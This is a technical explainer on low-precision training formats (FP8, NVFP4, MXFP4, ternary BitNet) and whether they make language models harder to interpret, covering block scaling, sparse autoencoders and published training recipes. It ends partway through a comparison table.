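# Will low-precision number formats make future AI models harder to interpret?

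## What are number formats, and what does interpretability read?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by multiplying large tables of numbers. Some of these numbers, the weights or parameters, are set during training and then stay fixed. Others, the activations, are computed anew for each input. A number format is the rule for storing each number in a fixed number of bits. Developers long trained large models in 16-bit formats, but they are now moving to shorter ones because shorter numbers take up less memory and chips can multiply them faster. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes 8-bit training as widely adopted and reports on a 12-billion-parameter model trained mostly in 4 bits.

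Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behavior from the numbers inside it. Researchers hope, for example, to detect when a model is lying without relying on what it writes. Short formats make the numbers they study coarser, which may make their work harder.

### Range and fineness

A floating-point format works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits gives an exponent, and the remaining bits give a fraction, the mantissa. As Hao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models*, explain, the exponent controls the range of the format and the mantissa its precision. Engineers write the split as ExMy, with x exponent bits and y mantissa bits. Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, an industry standard for small formats, give the value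 of a stored number as

value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M ÷ 2^m)

S, E and M are the whole numbers stored in the sign, exponent and mantissa fields, m is the number of mantissa bits, and the bias is a constant that allows negative exponents. When E is 0, the exponent becomes 1 − bias and the 1 in the last bracket disappears, so the format can represent zero.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Steps from 1 to 2 |
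|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1,024 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

BF16, the usual baseline for large models, is the same length as FP16 but has a much wider range and less precision. Neighboring BF16 numbers are still less than one percent apart. The gap is roughly 7 to 12 percent in E4M3 and a third or more in FP4.

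FP4 is small enough to list in full. Its exponent bias is 1. An exponent field of 0 yields 0 and 0.5, a field of 1 yields 1 and 1.5, a field of 2 yields 2 and 3, and a field of 3 yields 4 and 6. The sign bit adds their negatives. The largest value is only twelve times the smallest positive one.

Ternary models go further and allow most weights only three values. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (Sahai, Raj and Srivastava, 2026) describes the usual rule, which uses the mean magnitude, a, of the weights in a table or in one row of it. A weight whose magnitude exceeds a/2 becomes +a or −a, according to its sign, and every other weight becomes 0. If the mean magnitude is 0.02, weights of 0.015 and 0.07 both become 0.02, while −0.008 becomes 0. The best-known ternary model family, Microsoft's BitNet b1.58, is named for the roughly 1.58 bits of information in a choice among three values.

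### One scale for a whole block

On its own, FP4 would be useless for most neural networks, because nearly all of their weights are much smaller than 0.5 and would round to 0 or 0.5. Software therefore divides the numbers by a scale before rounding them, and multiplies by the same scale afterwards. A separate scale for every number would take more bits than the format saves, so neighboring numbers share one.

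In MXFP4, blocks of 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. That comes to (32 × 4 + 8) ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per number. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, has blocks of 16 and stores the scale in E4M3, so the scale can take values between powers of two. This uses 4.5 bits per number. NVFP4 also has a 32-bit scale for the whole table of numbers, which adds almost nothing to the total.

NVFP4 sets the scale so that the largest magnitude in the block maps to 6, the top of the FP4 range. If a block's largest magnitude is 6, the scale is 1, and a value of 0.2 rounds to 0 because it is closer to 0 than to 0.5. If the block also contains an outlier, a value far larger than its neighbors, such as 60, the scale becomes 60 ÷ 6 = 10. The available magnitudes are then 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60, and any magnitude below 2.5 rounds to 0.

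| Original value | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored without the outlier (scale 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | – |
| Stored with the outlier (scale 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 60 |

The outlier itself survives intact. The other numbers, which the format had told apart well enough, collapse into two values.

MXFP4 cannot use a scale of 10. The minimum rule in the specification gives a scale of 8, at which the outlier is clipped to 48, the top of the range, and everything up to 2 becomes 0. NVIDIA's engineers usually avoid clipping by rounding the scale up, here to 16. The outlier then becomes 64, and everything up to 4 becomes 0. An outlier also affects fewer neighbors in NVFP4, 15 rather than 31.

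Such outliers are common. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in transformers, the standard design for language models, the activations of a few tokens (words or pieces of words) largely determine the range, which leaves most other values poorly resolved.

### What researchers look for in the activations

A transformer carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of its input. This running vector is the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simplified equation for how one layer changes it:

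r_next(t) = r(t) + Attention(r)_t + MLP(r(t))

Here r(t) is the vector at token position t. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms each position separately. Both add their output to r(t), so any component's output can influence every later component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. This makes the stream a convenient place to look for what a model has computed so far.

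Researchers look for features in the stream because a single number there rarely means anything by itself. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for something recognizable, such as a topic or a property of the text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation vector as a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. To read one feature, a researcher measures how far the vector extends along its direction.

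This would be easy if every feature's direction were perpendicular to all the others. But an n-dimensional space can fit only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. The same space can fit exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

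Superposition makes features interfere with each other. In one toy network studied by Elhage and colleagues, five features share two dimensions and form a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbors. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature that is present with strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each of its two neighbors. A network can remove this interference by subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero. This fails when both neighbors of an absent feature are present, because their interference adds up to 0.62. Superposition therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely present at the same time. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this applies to real networks.

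The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the main tool for pulling overlapping features apart. It is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activation vectors from the model under study. Its first half, the encoder, turns a vector x into strengths f₁, f₂ and so on for a large dictionary of candidate features, most of which should be zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from them:

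x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature and b is a constant. Training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes the SAE to explain each vector with few features.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. In a sample of ten million tokens, 65 percent of the 34 million features were never active.

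To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, another to security flaws in code. Researchers then change a feature's activation to see how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues set the security-flaw feature to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security bug. Without the change, it wrote a correct program. This is much better evidence than a list of matching texts because it shows that the feature affects the output.

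A feature that activates weakly can still matter to a model's answer. When Claude 3 Sonnet was asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, it relied on features for Bryant, California and capitals, among others. The California feature ranked only 97th by strength of activation, and Templeton and colleagues found it by estimating how much each feature contributed to the answer. They admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, but it is a reason to care about what rounding does to small numbers.

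By following such a chain from input to output, researchers can find a circuit, a small part of the network that is responsible for a given behavior. Its parts may be attention heads and MLPs, or SAE features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which about 100 SAE features explained most of a 70-million-parameter model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. It took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of that ability. But the model broke down when the researchers removed the part of the residual stream that the SAEs had failed to reconstruct, so the circuit still depended on information that the SAE features didn't capture.

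### Inspectability as a cost

"Harder to interpret" is too vague to test. Training an SAE on any network produces a dictionary of directions, and these can look meaningful when they are not. Shi and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers froze an SAE's directions at random values and trained only the rest. On a test of how well a written description of a feature predicts when it is active, these SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. Finding interpretable features in a 4-bit model would therefore be very weak evidence about whether low precision makes models harder to interpret.

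Inspectability describes how much work and compute it takes to reach a finding about a model's internals with a given reliability. To measure it, a researcher has to name the finding, set an acceptable error rate, and count the hours and compute needed. A format makes models less inspectable if the same finding, at the same error rate, takes more work or compute in a model trained in that format than in a comparable BF16 model.

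Some interpretability methods already take a lot of compute. A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one named property in the activations, takes a single fit. Training SAEs for a small model takes hours. According to Shi and colleagues, one full public suite of SAEs took more than 20 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet with their methods would take much more compute than training the model did. A format that doubled the compute needed for a probe would hardly be noticeable, but doubling the compute for a full dictionary of features could make it impractical.

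Comparing how hard two models are to interpret requires looking for the same finding in both. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its mere presence in the activations to an explanation of what the network computes with it. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, because it shows that the information is in the activations but not whether the model uses it. A 4-bit model could therefore match a BF16 model on probes and still take far more work to explain.

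Reliability needs as much care, because the measurements are noisy. In an audit that Shi and colleagues review, scoring the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds gave a spread of 0.2 percent of the score on the steadiest measure and 23 percent on the noisiest. The audit estimates that two single measurements must differ by about 3.93 times this spread for the difference to be meaningful. That is less than 1 percent of the score on the steadiest measure and about 90 percent on the noisiest. Noise in the noisiest measure would hide many plausible effects of a number format.

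### When does the rounding happen?

Calling a model "4-bit" can mean any of three things, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

In post-training quantization, a developer trains the model in a format such as BF16, then rounds the finished weights and sometimes the activations. The model learns its features before this coarse rounding, so the rounding can disturb them but doesn't affect how they form. The original model also still exists, so a researcher can compare the two. Rounding usually makes the model somewhat less capable. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were rounded to 4-bit integers by two standard methods, its average on three benchmarks fell from 55.7 to 52.2 with one method and 51.2 with the other.

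Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training so that the model can adapt to the rounding. In the forward pass, where the model computes its output, the software replaces each weight with its rounded value. The arithmetic usually still runs in a longer format, so engineers call this fake quantization. The software applies updates to a high-precision copy of the weights, called the master weights. Updates too small to change a rounded weight can then add up until the weight crosses a threshold and rounds to a different value. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope doesn't show which way to move a weight. The common remedy is the straight-through estimator, which treats the function as a straight line when calculating the updates. Song and colleagues say this approximation is coarse but works.

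Ternary models belong in this category, although their makers often call them something else. Ma and colleagues call BitNet b1.58 2B4T a native 1-bit model because it had ternary weights from the start of training. But the ternary values exist only in the forward pass, and training updates a higher-precision copy of the weights. The model averaged 55.0 on the same three benchmarks, well above the rounded versions of Qwen2.5. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

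A developer can also introduce rounding late in training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company post-trained both models with most of their weights in MXFP4. Post-training is the stage of training that follows the initial training on large amounts of text, so this is not post-training quantization. The models could still adapt to the rounding, though most of their learning came earlier.

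Native low-precision training runs the main matrix multiplications in the small format, including those that compute the updates. It is the only approach that makes training much cheaper, and it matters most for future frontier models. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model is the main public example in 4 bits. After training on 10 trillion tokens of text, it scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while a counterpart trained in FP8 scored 62.62 percent. The two were about equally capable, but we can't tell from benchmark scores whether they used similar features to reach their answers.

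A model can also be released in a different format from the one it was trained in. NVIDIA's engineers ran those benchmark tests in BF16. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that the company later pretrained in NVFP4 and released in BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 versions. A researcher who downloads the BF16 version gets 16-bit weights, but the model's features formed during training with 4-bit multiplication.

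## Which parts of a model are really held in few bits during training?

Most numbers in "4-bit" training have 16 or 32 bits. The software rounds numbers to 4 bits just before certain matrix multiplications, which produce results in a longer format. The residual stream runs between these multiplications and stays in 16 bits, but most layers take a rounded copy of it as input.

### One training step in NVFP4

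NVIDIA sets out its recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. The recipe applies to linear layers, which multiply activations by a table of weights and account for most of the computation. Let W be the weights of such a layer, X its input activations, with one column per token, and Y its output. Training needs three multiplications per layer:

| Multiplication | Formula | Purpose |
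|---|---|---|
| Forward | Y = W X | Computes the layer's output |
| Activation gradient | G_X = Wᵀ G | Passes the error signal back to the preceding layer |
| Weight gradient | G_W = G Xᵀ | Shows how to change the weights |

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. It measures how the model's prediction error would change if each number in Y changed slightly. The raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

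A training step then runs as follows:

1. The optimizer, the part of the software that adjusts the weights, holds the master weights in FP32, a 32-bit floating-point format. The software rounds a copy of them to NVFP4.
2. The software also rounds X to NVFP4, and the chip computes Y. It multiplies the 4-bit numbers block by block, applies the scales to each block's sum, and adds up these sums in FP32.
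3. Y leaves the layer in BF16 or FP32. Normalization, nonlinear functions and the calculation of attention scores use these formats too.
4. On the way back, the software rounds G to NVFP4. The chip computes G_X and G_W from 4-bit inputs, and the results again have 16 or 32 bits.
5. The software adds up the weight gradients in FP32, and the optimizer uses them to update the master weights. The next step starts with a fresh 4-bit copy.

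The optimizer also keeps two running averages for each weight, both in FP32. Together with the master weight and its gradient, these take up 128 bits per weight, compared with about 4.5 bits for the rounded copy. The 4-bit numbers make training faster, but they are a small part of what the computer has to store.

### Three remedies for rounding errors

When NVIDIA's engineers rounded every linear layer to NVFP4 and did nothing else, training diverged early, meaning the loss stopped falling and began to rise. Their recipe adds three techniques, and dropping any one of them raised the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model.

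Two-dimensional block scales keep the weights consistent between the forward and backward passes. Without them, the same weight can get two different scales, because the chip requires each block of 16 numbers to lie along the dimension that the multiplication sums over. The blocks run along the rows of W in the forward multiplication and along its columns in the activation gradient, which uses W with rows and columns swapped. Suppose a weight of 2 shares a row block with a largest value of 6 and a column block with a largest value of 60. The forward pass uses a scale of 1 and keeps the weight at 2, while the backward pass uses a scale of 10 and rounds it to 0. The gradient is then computed for a slightly different network from the one that produced the output.

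To solve this, NVIDIA gives each square of 16 × 16 weights a single scale, so the weights round to the same values in the forward and backward passes. But an outlier among the weights now affects 255 others instead of 15. The engineers think weights tolerate this because training can adapt them to the available values. Activations and gradients keep their blocks of 16. Activations can still round differently in the two passes, but this did less harm in the engineers' tests.

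Stochastic rounding applies to the gradient G, so it affects the activation-gradient and weight-gradient multiplications. If a number is 0.1 after scaling, ordinary rounding always turns it into 0, because the next FP4 value is 0.5. Stochastic rounding rounds it to 0.5 with a probability of 20 percent and to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1 and the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

Stochastic rounding makes a single number less accurate than rounding to the nearest value does. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training diverged when engineers used stochastic rounding on weights or activations. The forward pass therefore uses rounding to nearest, which helps interpretability because it adds no randomness to the activations.

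The random Hadamard transform deals with outliers, and the recipe uses it only for the weight gradient. The transform multiplies a group of numbers by a matrix whose entries all have the same magnitude, so an outlier spreads over the whole group. In a group of four, for example, it turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4. No single number then forces a coarse scale on the others. If H is the matrix, the software transforms both inputs, and the two transforms cancel in the product:

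(A H)(Hᵀ B) = A B

NVIDIA applies the transform to groups of 16 values and flips some signs at random, so that outliers that happen to match the pattern of the matrix are less likely to survive. It also tried the transform on the other two multiplications in the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but this made the model worse. Doing so would also have meant transforming the weights differently in the forward and backward passes, which is the inconsistency that the square blocks avoid.

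The weight-gradient multiplication sums over tokens, so the transform mixes values from 16 tokens rather than 16 coordinates of one activation vector. The forward pass doesn't use the transform, so the activations that a researcher records and searches for features have the same coordinates as in a BF16 model.

### Which layers does NVIDIA exempt?

Even with these techniques, training diverged when every linear layer ran in FP4. The last layers are the most sensitive, and their weight gradients tend to have larger rounding errors. In the 12-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA used BF16 for the linear layers of the first two and last eight of the 62 blocks, which make up 16 percent of all linear layers. Tests suggested that keeping only the last four blocks in BF16 would have been enough.

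*Nemotron 3 Super* gives a fuller list of exemptions for the 120-billion-parameter model, which has 88 layers of three kinds. A few are attention layers. Others are Mamba layers, which also bring in information from earlier tokens but store it in a fixed-size summary. The rest are mixture-of-experts layers, which each contain 512 small MLPs called experts. The model uses 22 of these experts for each token.

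| Part of the model | Format | NVIDIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final 15% of the network | BF16 | Keeps training stable at large scale |
| Attention projections, including those for queries, keys and values | BF16 | Preserves the accuracy of the few attention layers |
| Embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors | BF16 | None given |
| Latent projections, which shrink vectors before the experts and expand them afterwards | BF16 | Costs almost no time |
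| Layers for predicting several tokens at once | BF16 | Preserves this ability |
| Mamba output projection | MXFP8 | Too many values became 0 in NVFP4 at smaller scales |
| All other linear layers | NVFP4 | – |

MXFP8 is an 8-bit relative of MXFP4, with a power-of-two scale for each block of 32 numbers.

Many parts of the model were exempt from NVFP4, but the experts were exempt only in the final 15 percent of the network. Each expert has two matrices of 1,024 × 2,688 weights, so the 512 experts in one layer hold about 2.8 billion weights. Most of the model's weights were therefore converted to NVFP4 throughout pretraining. NVIDIA tested a switch to MXFP8 near the end, found that it didn't improve accuracy on benchmarks, and stayed with NVFP4.

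*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained with the same recipe. There, the final 15 percent comes to 16 of 108 layers.

The exemptions complicate comparisons between layers of the same model. If features look cleaner near the end of Nemotron 3 Super than in the middle, the reason could be depth or number format, since the middle layers are in the NVFP4 part. Templeton and colleagues also trained their SAEs on the middle of a network, in their case Claude 3 Sonnet.

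### How does the 8-bit recipe compare?

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in FP8. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no earlier large open-source model had used FP8 for training. The recipe in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the work between short and long formats in much the same way as NVIDIA's:

| | NVFP4 recipe | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the three multiplications | FP4 | FP8 (E4M3) |
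| Weights that share a scale | 16 × 16 | 128 × 128 |
| Activations that share a scale | 16 | 128 |
| Results of the multiplications | BF16 or FP32 | BF16 or FP32 |
| Embeddings, output head, normalization, attention scores | BF16 or FP32 | BF16 or FP32 |
| Master weights and accumulated weight gradients | FP32 | FP32 |
| Optimizer's running averages | FP32 | BF16 |

The output head is the final table of weights, which turns the last vector into a score for each possible next token. DeepSeek also kept the router, which chooses the experts, in higher precision.

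FP8 works well enough that DeepSeek's recipe uses neither stochastic rounding nor Hadamard transforms. DeepSeek's main difficulty was accumulation, the adding up of products. Its H800 chips kept only about 14 bits while adding up FP8 products. In a test with random matrices where each result summed 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek therefore moved the running sum to FP32 after every 128 products. More generally, Hao and colleagues say that accumulation often becomes the bottleneck once the inputs shrink to 8 or 4 bits. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips produce the final sum in FP32.

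DeepSeek also uses FP8 for storage. The weight-gradient multiplication needs the layer's input X, so the software saves X during the forward pass, usually in FP8. The activations that come out of attention are more sensitive, so it saves them in a special 12-bit format, E5M6. When the model runs on many chips, the software sends activations to the experts in FP8 but returns the experts' outputs in BF16.

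Short formats cover only part of the saved activations. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software, reports that about 32 of the 131 gigabytes of activations in a model with DeepSeek-V3's design are eligible for FP8 storage. Some research systems go further. *Delta-Matching* (2026) mentions FP8-LM, which stores gradients and one of the optimizer's running averages in FP8, and COAT, which quantizes activations and both averages.

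### What precision does the residual stream have?

Training recipes that name a format for the residual stream keep it in 16 bits. *mHC* (2025), a DeepSeek paper on a new design for the stream, states this most clearly, giving the format as BF16. *Puro-2B* (2026), on a small model trained in FP8 on consumer graphics cards, is almost as explicit. Each of the model's linear layers rounds its BF16 inputs to FP8 just before the multiplication and returns a BF16 result to the rest of the model. FP8 operations still make up 72 percent of the model's computation.

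NVIDIA's NVFP4 paper doesn't name a format for the stream, but its recipe almost certainly keeps the stream in at least 16 bits. The stream starts as an embedding with at least 16 bits, each block adds an output with at least 16 bits, and no step in the recipe rounds the sum to fewer. DeepSeek-V3 appears to keep the stream in 16 bits or more too, since its software reads activations from memory in BF16 before rounding them to FP8. Standard software also keeps the stream out of FP8. *MOSS* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's Transformer Engine, the first framework for FP8 training, uses FP8 only in linear layers.

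Most of what interpretability researchers record is available in 16 bits or more: the residual stream, the outputs that attention and MLPs add to it, the attention scores, and the activations inside an MLP. An SAE trained on the residual stream of an NVFP4 model receives numbers as precise as those from a BF16 model. This rules out the simplest worry about low-precision training, that researchers would have only 4-bit activations to study.

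Before a linear layer uses a vector from the residual stream, the software normalizes it and rounds it to NVFP4. If one block of the normalized vector contains a value of 0.2 and an outlier of 60, the researcher sees 0.2 but the layer receives 0. An SAE could therefore find a weak feature in the stream that the next NVFP4 layer cannot fully use, although attention layers in Nemotron 3 Super would still receive it in BF16. A researcher can check for this by applying the same rounding to the recorded activations, which takes little compute but requires knowing the exact recipe.

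The stream's 16-bit format is also a poor guide to its accuracy, because each block computes its output from rounded inputs. That output already contains rounding errors when the model adds it to the stream. Storing the sum in BF16 only avoids adding much more error.

Someone who traces a circuit through the weights of an NVFP4 model should look at the rounded values, because the model used those in its multiplications during training.

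### DeepSeek-V4 learned in 8 bits and adapted to 4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two mixture-of-experts models, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek lists the base models, which have only been pretrained, as FP8. The released chat models hold their expert weights in FP4. The technical report contradicts some blog posts' conclusion that DeepSeek pretrained the models in FP4.

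The report introduces FP4 training in its chapter on post-training. Its chapter on pretraining doesn't name a number format. But the training software builds on that of DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek writes that it could add the FP4 step without modifying its existing FP8 framework. The base models are also labeled FP8, so FP8 pretraining is by far the most plausible reading.

The FP4 step is quantization-aware training. The software rounds the experts' FP32 master weights to MXFP4, then converts the result to FP8. The weights used in training therefore carry FP4 rounding error, even though the chip multiplies them in FP8.

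Converting FP4 to FP8 loses nothing as long as the scales don't vary too much. Every FP4 value fits into E4M3, and an MXFP4 scale is a power of two, so it changes only the exponent. But one FP8 block of 128 × 128 weights has a single scale, and it has to hold 512 MXFP4 blocks that each have their own. The wider range of E4M3 can accommodate the differences between those scales up to a limit. Based on the ranges of the two formats, the largest scale in the FP8 block could be about 16,000 times the smallest. DeepSeek checked that its weights stayed within the limit.

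During reinforcement learning, the model also generates text for the training process to score. DeepSeek uses real FP4 weights for this step so that the model behaves as it will after release.

DeepSeek-V4 also rounds part of its attention mechanism to FP4. To save computation on long texts, a component called the indexer selects which compressed pieces of the earlier text some attention layers will use. It selects them by comparing queries and keys in FP4. The keys and values that the model stores for attention itself are mostly in FP8. A researcher who wants to know why the model attended to one passage and ignored another will therefore have to work with low-precision numbers directly.

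DeepSeek-V4 also changes the residual stream through its mHC design, which gives each token four vectors instead of one. Each layer takes a weighted mixture of the four as input, adds its output to them in varying proportions, and mixes the four with each other. This change could affect an SAE more than the number format does. It also makes DeepSeek-V4 a poor test case for the effect of low precision, because a comparison with an older model could not separate the two changes.

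Like OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the chat models did most of their learning before the FP4 step, in their case from 32 to 33 trillion tokens. Findings about the chat models would therefore be evidence about how a model adapts to FP4 late in training, not about how it learns in FP4 from the start. The same caution applies to the open model Kimi K3, which, according to *Delta-Matching*, was post-trained with MXFP4 expert weights.

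### Ternary training

Ternary models take the weights to the extreme but are more generous with activations. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, introduced BitNet b1.58, which rounds each weight w with this formula:

w_ternary = RoundClip(w ÷ (γ + ε), −1, 1)

Here γ is the mean magnitude of all weights in the matrix, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RoundClip rounds to the nearest whole number and then limits the result to between −1 and 1. The layer later multiplies by γ, which gives the half-the-mean rule described earlier. The whole matrix shares one scale, whereas NVFP4 training uses one for every 256 weights.

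The activations that enter a linear layer become 8-bit integers. *BitNet Distillation* (2025) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified form is:

x_rounded = (m ÷ 127) × RoundClip(127x ÷ m, −128, 127)

where m is the largest magnitude in the token's activation vector. An outlier of 60 leads to steps of 60 ÷ 127, or about 0.47. A value of 0.2 still becomes 0, but 1, 2, 3 and 4 become about 0.94, 1.89, 2.83 and 3.78. In NVFP4, next to the same outlier, 1 and 2 both became 0, and 3 and 4 both became 5. On the other hand, the outlier in BitNet affects the entire vector, and in NVFP4 only its own block.

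Like the FP4 and FP8 recipes, BitNet rounds the inputs of linear layers and keeps the embeddings in full precision. The BitNet reports don't specify a format for the residual stream, but nothing in them suggests that the models round it.

To update the master weights, ternary training needs the straight-through estimator. Let Q(w) be the rounded weight and L the loss. By the chain rule,

dL/dw = dL/dQ × dQ/dw

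The rounding function Q is flat almost everywhere, so dQ/dw is nearly always zero, and the model would learn nothing with this derivative. The straight-through estimator replaces dQ/dw with 1, so the master weight receives the gradient computed for the rounded weight.

Suppose the mean magnitude is 0.02 and a master weight is 0.008. This weight is below the threshold of 0.01, so the model uses 0. If each training step raises the master weight by 0.0005, the first four increases don't affect the model's output. The fifth brings the master weight to 0.0105, and the weight the model uses jumps from 0 to 0.02.

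This takes one line of code, which computes w + (Q(w) − w). The result equals Q(w), but the program treats the part in brackets as a constant when it calculates gradients. *BitNet b1.58 Reloaded* (2024) describes this method of excluding the rounded values from the gradient calculation. The idea is older than large language models, and *Efficient and Robust Machine Learning for Real-World Systems* (2018) called the estimator the method of choice for training networks with very few bits per weight.

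The FP4 and FP8 recipes rely on the same approximation, computing a gradient for the rounded weights and applying it to the master weights. DeepSeek notes that its FP4 step is equivalent to the straight-through estimator. Ternary training differs mainly in how far a rounded weight jumps when its master weight crosses a rounding threshold.

The master weights of a ternary model usually have 16 bits each. *When are 1.58 bits enough?* (2024) explains that developers can discard them after training, because the forward pass only ever used the rounded weights. Ma and colleagues published the master weights of the 2-billion-parameter BitNet model separately, in BF16. These weights contain more detail than the rounded ones, but a researcher who loads them without rounding is inspecting a network that never produced an output during training.

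## How quickly are training formats getting smaller?

DeepSeek showed in December 2024 that 8-bit pretraining works for a very large model, and NVIDIA did the same for 4-bit pretraining in the spring of 2026. Nearly all the public detail about large low-precision runs comes from these two companies, so we know much more about which formats can work than about which ones developers usually use.

### Earlier formats took up to five years to become the default

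One way to estimate how quickly training formats are changing is to look at earlier changes. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, did this in *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), starting with 837 notable models from 2008 to 2025. A script searched each model's technical report and public code for terms such as "fp16" and "mixed_precision", then passed the surrounding text to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to identify which format the developers had used in training.

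This identified a format for 272 models, about a third. The researchers labeled 194 cases by hand and found that the script was wrong in 8. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, and the bigger problem is the 565 models without one. A larger collection of more than 1,500 models, 570 of them with a known format, showed very similar trends.

FP16 and BF16 each gained some early users in their first two years, reached half of models by about year three, and became the default within five years. In May 2025, Epoch AI described FP8 training as just emerging and projected that it could be standard by around 2028. If 2028 is FP8's fifth year and it follows the same pattern, it should reach half of models in about 2026. Epoch AI thought 4-bit training might come next but gave no date, because such training was still hard to keep stable.

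Two past cycles are little evidence, and only one of them made numbers shorter. FP16 replaced a 32-bit format, but BF16 is also 16 bits long. Developers had a reason to switch to BF16 even without savings, because its wider range makes training more stable. FP8 saves money but makes training less stable, which should slow its adoption. On the other hand, frontier training runs now cost far more than when FP16 was new, so a given percentage saved is worth more.

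A more serious weakness is that the data lack many high-profile recent models, whose formats Epoch AI could not determine because developers now publish fewer technical details. Epoch AI also found that early adopters of a format tend to be close to the frontier, often around or above the 90th percentile of training compute for their year. The data may therefore show a switch late, because the developers most likely to switch first are also the most likely to be missing.

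The study also gives every model the same weight. If five frontier models are trained in FP8 and 95 smaller ones in BF16, FP8's share is 5 percent, even if those five use most of the compute. The share of compute matters more than the share of models for whether frontier models will become harder to interpret.

### FP8 has worked at the largest public scale

FP8 training still looked doubtful in May 2024. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argued that a shorter format is cost-effective only if training stays about as stable as before and doesn't become more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. It concluded that the available FP8 methods were not robust enough to meet that standard. Meta stayed with BF16 for Llama 3.1, its large open model of the same year, according to the technical notes *low precision training*.

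Seven months later, DeepSeek released V3, a 671-billion-parameter model trained in FP8 on 14.8 trillion tokens. This showed that FP8 could work in a large run, but others still had to work out how to do it. *InfiR2* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, September 2025) attributed slow adoption to the lack of a comprehensive open-source recipe, and offered one. The translation company DeepL also adopted FP8 for training and deployment after installing a cluster of 544 NVIDIA H100 chips.

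DeepSeek almost certainly used FP8 again to train the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is the best evidence that the format is worth the trouble. The company would hardly have used FP8 on a model more than twice the size of the earlier one if it had found the format unreliable.

This evidence is consistent with Epoch AI's projection but doesn't confirm it. FP8 had early users within two years of its first large training run, but we know of too few cases to tell whether half of new models use it.

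### FP4 arrived about 18 months behind FP8

NVIDIA published its 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 model in September 2025, four months after Epoch AI's study. Two much larger models followed within a year. The table compares these models with the main FP8 runs and with BitNet, the best-documented ternary model.

| Model | Published | Pretraining format | Parameters (active per token) | Tokens | Compute, in 10²⁴ operations |
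|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | FP8 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 |
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | April 2025 | Ternary weights | 2 billion (all) | 4 trillion | 0.05 |
| NVIDIA's 12B model | September 2025 | NVFP4 | 12 billion (all) | 10 trillion | 0.7 |
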